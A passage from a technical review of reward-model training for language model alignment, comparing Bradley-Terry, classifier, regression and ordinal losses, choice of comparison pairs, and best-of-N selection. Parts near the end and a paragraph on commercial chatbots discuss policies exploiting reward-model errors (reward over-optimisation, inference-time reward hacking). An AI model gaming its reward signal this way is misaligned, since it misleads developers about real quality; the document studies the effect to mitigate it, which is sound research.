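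Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and again found that classifiers generally did better. They used the same golden reward model as for the Helpful data, so the experiment changed the prompts but kept the same standard of quality. Before the paper appeared, Sun, Shen and Ton had made a more modest claim on their project page, where they called the classifier comparable to BT in most experiments and better when labels were fewer or noisier.

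The experimental design limits what we can conclude from the lead. The golden reward model gives every response a single score, so the data contain no cycles, no groups of annotators with opposite tastes and no differences that annotators systematically miss. The embeddings come from a small frozen model, unlike those of most large reward models. Sun and colleagues trained both networks with the same learning rate and stopping rule to isolate the effect of the loss, but the same settings can suit one loss better than another.

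The test also suits the classifier, because picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt depends only on their order. A reward model could distort every gap between scores and still pick the best response, as long as it kept the order right. Sun and colleagues ruled out testing with reinforcement learning because it would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each set-up. Their results are therefore evidence about ranking, and can't show whether the classifier's scores would work as well in a use that depends on the gaps.

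### Why BT might lose on labels that fit its formula

The simulated labels follow the BT formula exactly at every β, because changing β only rescales the scores BT has to learn. With β = 3, for example, it learns gaps three times as large. This is a reason to expect BT to perform best at every noise level.

BT leads with clean labels because the classifier ignores the opponent. When annotators rarely err, a response's chance of winning depends largely on its opponent. At β = 10, a response almost never beats one that is two points better, and almost always beats one that is two points worse. At β = 0.5, the same chances are 27% and 73%, so the classifier loses less information by ignoring the opponent when labels are noisy. This explains why the classifier catches up with BT, but not why it overtakes BT.

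Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier has an easier target because a response's overall win rate, which averages over opponents, varies less than its chance of beating a particular opponent. The win rate does vary less, but this doesn't make the labels less noisy. In the earlier example with true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, a single label has a variance of 0.25. Differences in the chance of winning a particular pairing account for 0.17 of this, and differences in overall win rate for only 0.12. This leaves 0.13 of the variance as noise for the classifier, compared with 0.08 for BT.

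The remaining explanations are conjecture. At the start of training, when all scores are near zero, both losses push the winner's score up and the loser's score down with the same strength of 0.5, so the classifier network's advantage must arise later.

Overfitting is one possible cause. The networks have about 2.6 million weights and are trained on at most 40,000 labels, nearly 30% of which are wrong at β = 1. The BT network can fit a wrong label just by reversing the order of two scores, whereas the classifier has to move one score above zero and the other below it. The classifier may therefore memorise wrong labels more slowly.

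*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty to the BT loss that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero. This raised accuracy by over 5% compared with plain BT on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The classifier's loss also keeps scores centred around zero, because half of its examples are winners and half are losers. Part of the classifier's lead may therefore come from a constraint that developers could add to BT, though this evidence is indirect.

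The classifier's lead may also come from the shared training settings. BT learns slowly from pairs with similar embeddings, so a stopping rule that works well for the classifier may end BT's training too early. Tuning the settings separately for each loss would show whether the classifier still performs better.

### Regression on ratings

Some datasets contain a rating for each response, from people or from another language model. A developer can fit these ratings directly by minimising

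(r(A) − rating of A)²

averaged over all responses. Alternatively, the developer can turn each pair of ratings into a choice and use BT. This discards the size of the difference, since ratings of 9 and 3 produce the same label as ratings of 5 and 4. It is also possible to compare responses and keep the size, by minimising

((r(A) − r(B)) − (rating of A − rating of B))²

averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt.

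*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when regression on differences between ratings beats regression on the ratings themselves. It assumes that a rating consists of a part the model can learn, a shift that affects every response to the same prompt equally, and random noise. Taking the difference between two ratings for the same prompt removes the shift.

In the earlier example with key facts, half the posts get summaries with two and three facts, and the other half get summaries with five and six. Suppose that each fact adds one point to the rating. If raters treat all posts alike, regression on ratings estimates the value of a fact with a tenth of the variance of regression on differences, because it also uses differences between posts. But suppose that raters are stricter on long posts and mark their summaries, the ones with five and six facts, three points lower.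 Summaries with two, three, five and six facts then get average ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 3. Regression on ratings now gives an estimate of only 0.1 points per fact, while regression on differences still gives the correct value of 1.

Lee and colleagues prove error bounds that reflect this trade-off. For reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, neither method is always better. Regression on differences removes the error from prompt-wide shifts, but its estimates can be much noisier if responses to the same prompt have similar features. The comparison is more favourable to differences when the reward function comes from a finite list of candidates. Their bound then has no term for the shifts, and one of its other terms shrinks with the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts, so it is ten times smaller with ten responses per prompt.

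Lee and colleagues cite experiments with equally mixed results. In one, a reward model trained on pairs led to better mathematical reasoning than one trained by regression on estimated values. In a set of ranking experiments, the better method depended on how the algorithm measured similarity between items.

A developer can also train one network on both preference comparisons and ratings. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a network one output for overall preference, trained with BT, and further outputs for ratings of separate qualities, trained with regression. They report that the regression training makes the BT output harder to exploit, and that the BT training improves the rating outputs enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

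Zhang and colleagues also prove that accurate scores imply accurate preference probabilities, because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4. For example, if the scores have a root-mean-square error of 0.2, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 10 percentage points on average. This assumes that the ratings are in the same units as BT scores, which ratings from 1 to 10 may not be.

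### Margins and graded labels

Annotators often report how strongly they prefer a response, and plain BT ignores this. One remedy is to require a larger gap when the preference is clearer:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Lee and colleagues mention that the creators of UltraFeedback used a margin of this kind with pairs they had built from GPT-4's ratings.

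A margin changes the meaning of the scores. Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time. Plain BT fits a score gap of 1. If every label has a margin of 1, the best gap grows to about 1.6. A still ranks above B, but the logistic function of the gap no longer equals the share of people who prefer A.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep the link to probabilities. They give each label a number z between 0 and 1 and minimise

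−z · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A label of z = 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better, and 0.5 means a tie. If every label is 0 or 1, the loss is the BT loss. If every annotator chooses z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's.

The only assumption is that labels are right on average, meaning that for any pair, the mean label z equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose this share is 80%. Annotators who can only choose between 0 and 1 should answer 1 in 80% of cases, which gives the labels a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, they could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model, but the graded labels are less noisy, which matters when data is limited.

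Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity of the training problem, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Their experiments compared labels with two, three and five levels, and labels that gave the exact share. Finer labels raised accuracy, both on pairs like the training data and on pairs from other sources. In a second experiment, with the number of labels held constant, replacing some clear preferences with ties also helped.

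These gains matter because developers often discard data on preference strength. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama team recorded four levels of it, but for Llama 3 it trained only on pairs in the top two levels and treated those levels as the same.

The assumption about averages is doubtful for ordinary annotators. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, 100% of people prefer A, but a developer who codes "slightly better" as 0.75 will record 75%. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then have to predict how many people prefer a response, which may be harder than judging it themselves.

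Yet breaking the assumption could make the scores more useful. If everyone prefers the same response, binary labels push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, but graded labels produce a gap of only 1.1 when everyone answers "slightly better".

### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The language model reads the prompt and response, and the researchers take its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next word. No new output layer is necessary. Write p(s) for the probability that A's rating is s and q(t) for the probability that B's is t. The model's predicted probability that A wins is

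P(A preferred to B) = Σ p(s) · q(t), summed over all s greater than t

and training minimises −log P for the response that the annotator preferred. The final reward is the average rating.

Suppose the model gives A a 7 or an 8 with equal probability, and B a 6 or a 7. A then wins with probability 75%, and the two tie at 7 with probability 25%. The formula gives no credit for ties, so if the model were certain that both responses deserve a 7, the predicted probability that A wins would be zero and the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even when the two are about equally good. The researchers regard this pressure as an advantage for reinforcement learning, but it means the gaps between scores may not reflect real differences in quality.

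BT is the special case of the continuous version of this model in which each score follows a Gumbel distribution with a fixed shape. The digit version can also give a response's score distribution two peaks, for instance at 2 and 8, when annotators disagree.

When the researchers replaced their loss with BT on the same 32-billion-parameter model, performance fell by 1.1% to 2.1% across benchmarks. They also compared several losses on conversations in which a chatbot plays a character, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The test had 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The table gives, in percent, pairwise accuracy and how often annotators had marked the top-scoring response as good. In the last row, training also used labels of good, normal or bad for individual responses.

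| Loss | Role-play data: pairs | Role-play data: top pick good | Mixed data: pairs | Mixed data: top pick good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 70.4 | 48.6 | 73.8 | 51.2 |
| BT with margin | 71.0 | 49.3 | 75.3 | 53.4 |
| Ordinal | 71.3 | 49.4 | 74.4 | 54.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 72.1 | 50.7 | 75.8 | 55.8 |

The ordinal loss beats plain BT in every column, but adding a margin to BT gives most of the same gain. With mixed data, BT with a margin has higher pairwise accuracy than the ordinal loss. With 500 questions, the standard error of a top-pick figure is about 2 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The quality labels appear to help more than the change of loss, at least with mixed data.

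Quality labels also give the scores an absolute meaning. The researchers had experts select 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. After training with quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter model mostly rated the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. A developer could use such scores to reject weak responses outright, which is difficult with BT scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

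### Matching the loss to the labels

BT is a sensible default when annotators have made binary choices with few mistakes. It is also the safer option when responses to the same prompt have been compared with very different responses. Of the losses for binary choices discussed here, it is the only one designed to recover the gaps between rewards. Developers still use it for large models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes commercial chatbots, uses a BT model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to provide scores for reinforcement learning.

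The developers of those chatbots also train a second model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner. They measure win rates with both this model and the BT model, so that a policy that exploits one model's mistakes is less likely to look like an improvement.

The classifier's advantages are clearest for someone with fixed embeddings, noisy labels and little computing power, who only needs to rank responses to the same prompt. LightGBM worked well with its default settings. The evidence for the classifier is weaker for a large model whose embeddings change during training, because the 12,000 runs didn't cover such models and the comparison on role-play data didn't include the classifier.

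Ratings are worth fitting directly if raters apply the same standard to every prompt. If they don't, a developer can fit the differences between ratings instead. If annotators have recorded ties or how strong their preferences are, graded labels use that information with almost no extra work. The ordinal loss makes most sense for a developer who also has quality labels and wants a threshold for acceptable responses.

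The choice of benchmark may matter more than the choice of loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces results for several 27-billion-parameter reward models that DeepSeek trained by different methods. The BT model scored 66.7% on the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations that tests for correct answers, compared with 59.8% for a model that writes a critique before scoring. But the critique-writing model did better on RMB, another benchmark of reward models, scoring 69.0% compared with 57.9% for the BT model.

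## Choosing which responses to compare

Developers normally pair two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that neither the BT loss nor the classifier requires this, and they argue that annotators would label more accurately if the responses answered different prompts. Their argument depends on what a label is for and whether people can make such comparisons at all.

### What a comparison across prompts adds

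A reward model that scores embeddings treats a prompt and its response as a single input. The BT loss needs two such inputs and a label, so it works just as well when the label marks a summary of one post as better than a summary of another. The convergence theorem also covers these pairs because it does not assume that the prompts match.

Labels that compare answers to the same prompt don't determine the offset between rewards for different prompts. Suppose answers A and B to one prompt have true rewards of 3 and 2, and answers C and D to another have true rewards of 0 and −1. A model that scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1 has the same loss on same-prompt pairs as one that scores them 1, 0, 1 and 0, because both put a gap of 1 between A and B and between C and D. Comparing B with C distinguishes the two models. People would prefer B 88% of the time, as the first model predicts, while the second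 predicts 27%.

If every prompt had its own free offset, linking the offsets of N prompts would take at least N − 1 comparisons between responses to different prompts. Fewer can be enough for a network because it computes the offset from features of the prompt. The effect of these features cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ.

Drawing both responses in every pair at random from the whole dataset also helps the classifier, which needs responses to face similar opponents. All responses then face the same distribution of opponents, so the classifier can learn one ranking for the whole dataset.

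### How accurate labels are when rewards are Gaussian

Sun and colleagues work out label accuracy for a simple case. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and their true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. As in the simulations, an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(β · gap). The difference between the two rewards has variance 2s², and averaging over it gives the share of correct labels. This depends only on β²s²:

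| β²s² | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The printed figures are too low. They are the correct values for β²s² of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, which suggests that the calculation used the variance of one reward instead of the variance of the difference. The formula is right, so the error affects only the examples.

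The table also shows the effect of comparing responses to different prompts. Suppose average response quality varies between prompts, following a Gaussian with standard deviation t. The difference in quality between responses to two random prompts then has variance 2(s² + t²). If β, s and t are all 1, accuracy rises from 72.5% for same-prompt pairs to 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs. If t² is 3 instead, it rises to 82.8%.

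Some of this extra accuracy concerns the prompts. When t² is 3 and s² is 1, three quarters of the variance in the differences comes from the prompts, so the labels mostly show which prompts tend to get good answers. This doesn't directly help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

### Theorem 11 and its proof

Sun and colleagues' Theorem 11 generalises the example. It assumes that each prompt's rewards follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, apart from a shift and a stretch, and that an annotator's chance of being right, ξ, is a smooth, concave function of the gap, so it rises more slowly as the gap grows. Under these conditions, labels on responses to two random prompts are on average at least as accurate as labels on two responses to one prompt.

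The proof first shows that moving the centres of two distributions apart raises accuracy, because more of the differences move away from zero than towards it. It then considers prompts whose rewards have different spreads, s₁ and s₂. Same-prompt differences have spreads of √2 · s₁ and √2 · s₂. Since ξ is concave, the average accuracy at these two spreads is no higher than the accuracy at their midpoint, (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The cross-prompt spread, √(s₁² + s₂²), is at least as large as that midpoint.

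The second step assumes that the difference between two draws has the same shape as a single draw, only wider. This is true for Gaussian rewards but not for every distribution the theorem covers. The difference between two uniform draws, for example, has a triangular distribution.

The conclusion is nevertheless correct, without any assumption about the shape of the distributions. Suppose a response to the first prompt has probability a of falling inside a given window on the reward scale, and a response to the second has probability b. Two responses to the same prompt both fall inside with probability a² or b², depending on the prompt, which averages (a² + b²)/2. For responses to different prompts, the probability is ab, which is never larger than that average. This holds for windows of any width and position, so same-prompt pairs are close together at least as often at every scale. If ξ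 is concave, the chance of a wrong label equals a constant plus a weighted sum of these probabilities over all windows, so same-prompt labels are also wrong at least as often.

Concavity matters. Suppose annotators guess when the gap between two rewards is below 1.5 and are always right when it is larger. Answers to one prompt have a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and every answer to a second prompt has a reward of 1. Labels comparing two answers to the same prompt are then right 75% of the time for the first prompt and 50% for the second. Comparisons between the two prompts always have a gap of 1, so those labels are right only 50% of the time.

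The more doubtful assumption is that annotators judge a gap equally well whether or not the two responses answer the same prompt. In the example where β, s and t are all 1, cross-prompt labels lose their advantage if the task is strange enough to lower β below 0.71.

### Cross-prompt labels in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels with the simulated annotators from their 12,000 runs, mainly with 40,000 labels and β = 1. Reward models trained on random cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on random same-prompt pairs. This held for the BT network and both classifiers, and also on prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues call the improvement substantial but show it only in charts.

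To find out why, they changed how they paired responses to the same prompt. In one version they ranked ten responses by golden reward and compared the two in the middle. In another they compared the best with the worst. The gaps and accuracies below are the values expected for Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

| Same-prompt pairs | Average gap | Correct labels | Effect of switching to cross-prompt pairs |
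|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle responses of ten | 0.25 | 56% | Large gain |
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 72.5% | Clear gain |
| Best and worst of ten | 3.08 | 94% | Little gain, no evident harm |

With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a reward model that improved on the language model's ordinary responses. This is unsurprising if the labels were barely more accurate than chance. Across the three versions, the gain from cross-prompt labels had a strong negative correlation with the average same-prompt gap.

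Sun and colleagues also report that the average reward gap was about the same for random pairs as for middle pairs, and conclude that everyday preference data lack diversity. If rewards were Gaussian, the average gap would be more than four times as large for random pairs as for middle pairs. Either the actual rewards are far from Gaussian or the two gaps are only roughly similar.

These experiments could not test the doubtful assumption. A golden reward model scores every prompt and response, so the simulated annotator compares a poem with a proof as easily as it compares two poems. If the golden model itself learned from same-prompt comparisons, its offsets between prompts aren't based on human judgement, and the cross-prompt labels pass them on. The offsets can't explain the better picks, however, because each pick was from 500 responses to a single prompt. So within the simulation, cross-prompt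 labels did improve the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

### Close pairs measure gaps and distant pairs show order

Sun and colleagues present two analyses with different aims, and their advice seems to conflict. The convergence analysis favours comparing responses with similar rewards, while the analysis of label accuracy favours comparing responses whose rewards are far apart.

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. Under the BT model, one label contributes p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward gap between two responses, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. After n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). The table compares the Fisher information per label with how much a label reveals about which response is better, if the size of the gap is known and each response is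 equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

| True gap | Correct labels | Bits about the order | Information about the gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.235 | 17 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.007 | 602 |

A label on a distant pair almost settles the order but provides little information about the size of the gap, since people would choose the same response at a gap of 5 or 8. A label on a close pair leaves the order uncertain but provides more information about the size of the gap. If only the order matters, distant pairs are the natural choice. But choosing the best of several good answers depends on comparing responses that are close in quality, and a label on a distant pair helps with that only if the model can generalise from it to other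 responses.

That transfer happens through shared features, and it changes which pairs are most informative. When the score is a weight times a feature, a label's information about the weight is

x² · p(1 − p)

where x is the difference in the feature between the two responses. In the earlier example, each key fact in a summary adds 1 point of reward. A pair that differs by one fact gives 0.20 units of information about the weight, two facts give 0.42, three give 0.41 and five give 0.17. The maximum is at a gap of 2.4, where people choose the better response 92% of the time. For a model with shared features, the best pairs are therefore neither near-ties nor foregone conclusions.

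### Selecting pairs before people label them

Which pairs are most informative depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Active learning therefore alternates between labelling and training, using the current model to choose the next pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this method to BT reward models.

A real model has many weights, so the Fisher information becomes a matrix. Each pair contributes the products of its feature differences, multiplied by p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues choose the batch that maximises the determinant of the summed matrix, a classical rule called D-optimality. A large determinant means that the labels will leave only a small region of plausible weights. Suppose there are two features and every pair is an even match. If two pairs both differ by 1 on only the first feature, the determinant is 0 because neither pair provides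 information about the second weight. If one of them instead differs by 1 on only the second feature, the determinant is 0.0625.

For a neural network, Shen and colleagues apply the rule to the inputs of its last layer, then retrain the whole network after the pairs are labelled. Each round starts with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each. They draw 20,000 candidate pairs from these and select between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so they use an approximation that ranks pairs individually.

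One study compared eight selection methods on the Helpful and Harmless data, with responses from three language models and golden reward models as annotators. One method selects the pairs for which the current model's predicted preference is closest to even, another selects those with the largest predicted gap, and a third selects only for variety in feature differences. D-optimality and a version that also counts the information in earlier labels gave the best rankings and the best picks from 500 responses, with less variation between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved results further. Retraining on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so annotation still takes most of the time.

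Cross-prompt candidates improved results for every method in most cases, and helped the method that selects near-ties most. This makes sense, because two responses to different prompts can differ in many features even when their predicted rewards are close enough to make the label uncertain.

If the embedding misses a quality that people care about, two responses that differ only in that quality have nearly the same features, and D-optimality won't select them for comparison. Simulations with good embeddings may hide this weakness. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on informative embeddings.

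*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, also recommends using Fisher information to choose pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a related rule for a model that keeps a range of plausible weights. The rule selects the pair whose label would reveal most about which weights are right. Suppose half of the plausible weights give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. A label then provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If all of them give A a 50% chance, the average prediction is the same but the label provides no information about the weights. The rule can therefore distinguish a pair on which the plausible weights disagree from a genuine tie.

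### Filtering pairs after people label them

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter pairs that are already labelled. They train a reward model on the full dataset, use it to predict the gap for each pair, and discard pairs with small gaps. They then train a second reward model on the rest.

Their justification compares two losses. The usual loss counts the single recorded label. The other weights both possible labels by their probabilities, as if many people had judged the pair. If the recorded label favours the better response, the squared difference between the two losses is

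(1 − p)² · gap²

where p is the probability that people prefer the better response. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that a high and consistent p brings the losses closer together. But p depends on the gap, so the factors have to stay together. Their product is zero for an exact tie, peaks at 0.078 for a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.020 for a gap of 3. By this measure, near-ties are as harmless as very distant pairs, so the argument doesn't justify removing them.

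The evidence about label noise is stronger. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest predicted gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half, and it agreed with the original human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with the original label less than half the time. Filtering out small-gap pairs therefore removes many doubtful labels. It probably also removes pairs with a clear winner that the first reward model missed, since GPT-4 was unanimous on a fair number of small-gap pairs.

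Lin and colleagues report that filtering led to better policies after reinforcement learning for three language models, as judged by GPT-4. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is the accuracy that the BT formula predicts from the reward model's own score gaps. Training on distant pairs may raise it just by spreading the scores out.

The results of Shen and colleagues don't contradict this. In their experiments, selecting the largest predicted gaps before labelling did worse than D-optimality, which also selects for variety. Filtering is for a developer who has already paid for the labels, some of which are wrong. A developer who can still choose what to label would do better to avoid near-duplicates than to seek the largest gaps.

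### Whether people can compare answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues argue that if every response has a single true reward and people judge by it, any two responses can be compared, even when they answer different prompts. They add that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which answers are good, so answers to the two versions should be comparable. This is persuasive for near-identical prompts. For a poem and a proof, the argument assumes that people judge both by a single reward, which is in doubt. An annotator might favour the harder task, the more important topic or the more familiar subject, and that habit would become part of the reward learned by BT.

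Shen and colleagues also cite relative preference optimisation, a 2024 method, as empirical support. Sun and colleagues say that this method contrasts responses to similar prompts while training the policy directly, and that its paper does not cover how best to use annotators.

*The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* (Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, 2018) provides human evidence from research on video quality. People compared compressed versions of five videos, at first only with other versions of the same video. Then 15 people compared versions of different videos, such as a hurdles race and a street market, and judged which had better quality in terms of compression artefacts. A separate group made a similar number of extra same-video comparisons, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the new kind of pair from that of more data.

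The fitted scores had a correlation of 0.925 with people's direct ratings of the videos with the extra same-video comparisons, and 0.979 with the cross-video comparisons. The fitted scale also became more consistent across videos. One unit had corresponded to between 5.6 and 9.4 rating points, depending on the video, and this range narrowed to between 6.5 and 8.4. Confidence intervals narrowed for 17 of the 20 combinations of video and compression level, and by more than half for one of the videos.

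So people can make useful comparisons between different things when they are asked about one narrow quality, though Zerman and colleagues had also shown participants in the video study examples of compression artefacts beforehand. Annotators might likewise be able to compare answers to different prompts when asked which contains more factual errors. The video study gives little reason to expect the same success when they are asked which answer is better, because they then have to weigh many qualities against different requests.

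Developers can get much of the benefit of cross-prompt labels without collecting them. In simulation, these labels helped little when responses to the same prompt already differed widely in quality. One way to get such differences is to draw the responses from different models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, each pair contained responses from two different models to the same prompt, and three to five annotators compared them. Such comparisons don't determine the reward offset between prompts, but that offset isn't needed to choose among answers to one prompt.

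## Using the scores to pick the best of several responses

Sun and colleagues' argument fits best-of-N sampling better than other uses of the scores, because only the order of the scores within a prompt affects which response the developer returns.

### Where a correct order is enough

One reward model scores the three responses from the earlier example, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 4, as 5, 7 and 11. Another scores them as 1, 8 and 64. Both lead to the same choice, as would any strictly increasing transformation of the true rewards, even one that differs between prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments and noted that this made no difference to best-of-N.

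The same is true when a developer keeps the top few responses to each prompt and trains the policy on them. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate the whole distribution of best-of-N outputs, and its objective also depends only on how the rewards rank responses.

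*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N. Such a model ranks every pair of responses in the same order as the true reward, so it picks the best of any N samples. No other reward model can do better, because best-of-N can only return a response from the sample. Policy gradient methods have no such guarantee, since they also need the scores to be far enough apart.

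Small changes to the procedure can break the invariance. If the developer keeps every response that scores above 3, they keep one response when the scores are 1, 2 and 4, all three when they are 5, 7 and 11, and two when they are 1, 8 and 64. Keeping the top tenth of each prompt's samples preserves the invariance.

The result also depends on more than the ranking when samples are weighted by their reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies one such method, soft best-of-N, as a way to limit over-optimisation. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N samples at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). With λ = 1, it picks the best of the three responses 84% of the time under the first set of scores, 98% under the second and practically always under the third.

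### How often best-of-N returns each response

Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample from the policy scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses have the same score, the difference is the chance that y comes out on top:

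P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami and colleagues derive this formula. The scores enter it only through each response's rank among the policy's own samples. Suppose the policy writes A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, and that their true rewards are 1, 2 and 4. If the reward model has the order right, then:

| N | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
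| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 6% | 59% | 34% | 2.63 |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% | 3.63 |

N also limits how far the output can move from the policy, whatever the scores are. No response becomes more than N times as likely, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had treated this upper bound as the exact value.

Best-of-N achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the original policy. If the policy can write a great many different responses, the best of 4 scores higher than a single fresh sample 80% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.64. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the policy with the highest possible win rate for each level of divergence, and by its formulas that policy reaches 80% at a divergence of 0.62. But these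 wins are measured with the same scores used to select the responses, so they reflect real quality only if the scores rank the responses correctly.

### 98% of pairs right, and the worst response wins

Real reward models are never perfectly accurate, and even a nearly correct ranking can lead to a bad response being selected. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 responses correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 99 that include the worst response are in the wrong order, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 98%. But a developer who uses the model to pick the best of the 100 responses will get the worst one.

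Smaller samples do less damage. Number the responses from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), and suppose the developer scores a random N of them. The misranked response is among them with probability N/100, and wins whenever it is. The average quality of the pick is:

| N | Chance of picking the worst | Average with this reward model | Average with a perfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
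| 2 | 2% | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| 9 | 9% | 82.9 | 90.9 |
| 25 | 25% | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0 | 99.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

Quality peaks at N = 9. At N = 50, choosing by score is slightly worse than choosing at random.

Where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. A reward model that reverses the order of the 15 worst responses gets 105 pairs wrong, slightly more than the model above, but best-of-100 still returns the best response every time.

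### Why errors at the top count more as N grows

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-N by the percentile of the response it picks. Write u for the share of the policy's samples that score below a given response, and Q(u) for the average true reward of responses at that point. The average true reward of the pick is then

∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. The weight N · u^(N−1) is the same for all responses when N = 1 and piles up near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of all picks come from the top 1% of scores. A test on ordinary pairs hardly touches that region.

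Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, turn this into a bound. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two random samples from the policy, on the grounds that monotone transformations of the scores don't change which response best-of-N picks and so shouldn't change the measured error. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as the policy does, so it can magnify this error by at most a factor of N. If 2% of pairs are misordered, the pick's true win rate against an ordinary sample could fall short of what the scores imply by up to 20 percentage points at N = 10, and at N = 50 the bound guarantees nothing.

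Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in the worst case, if the goal is a high win rate. The result doesn't carry over to average true reward. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss in a win rate, so a low rate of misordered pairs doesn't limit how much true reward a mistake can lose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies average reward, and constructs cases in which best-of-N loses at least 0.17 · √N times the reward model's root-mean-square error. Best-of-N ignores the gaps between learned scores, but the amount of reward lost to its errors still depends on the gaps in true reward.

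### What happens to true quality in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this over-optimisation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers, and smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. As N grew, the true reward of the picks rose and then fell. It followed the curve

d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their labels contained no mistakes, since the better response always won, so noisy labels can't have caused the decline. Larger reward models and more data made it milder.

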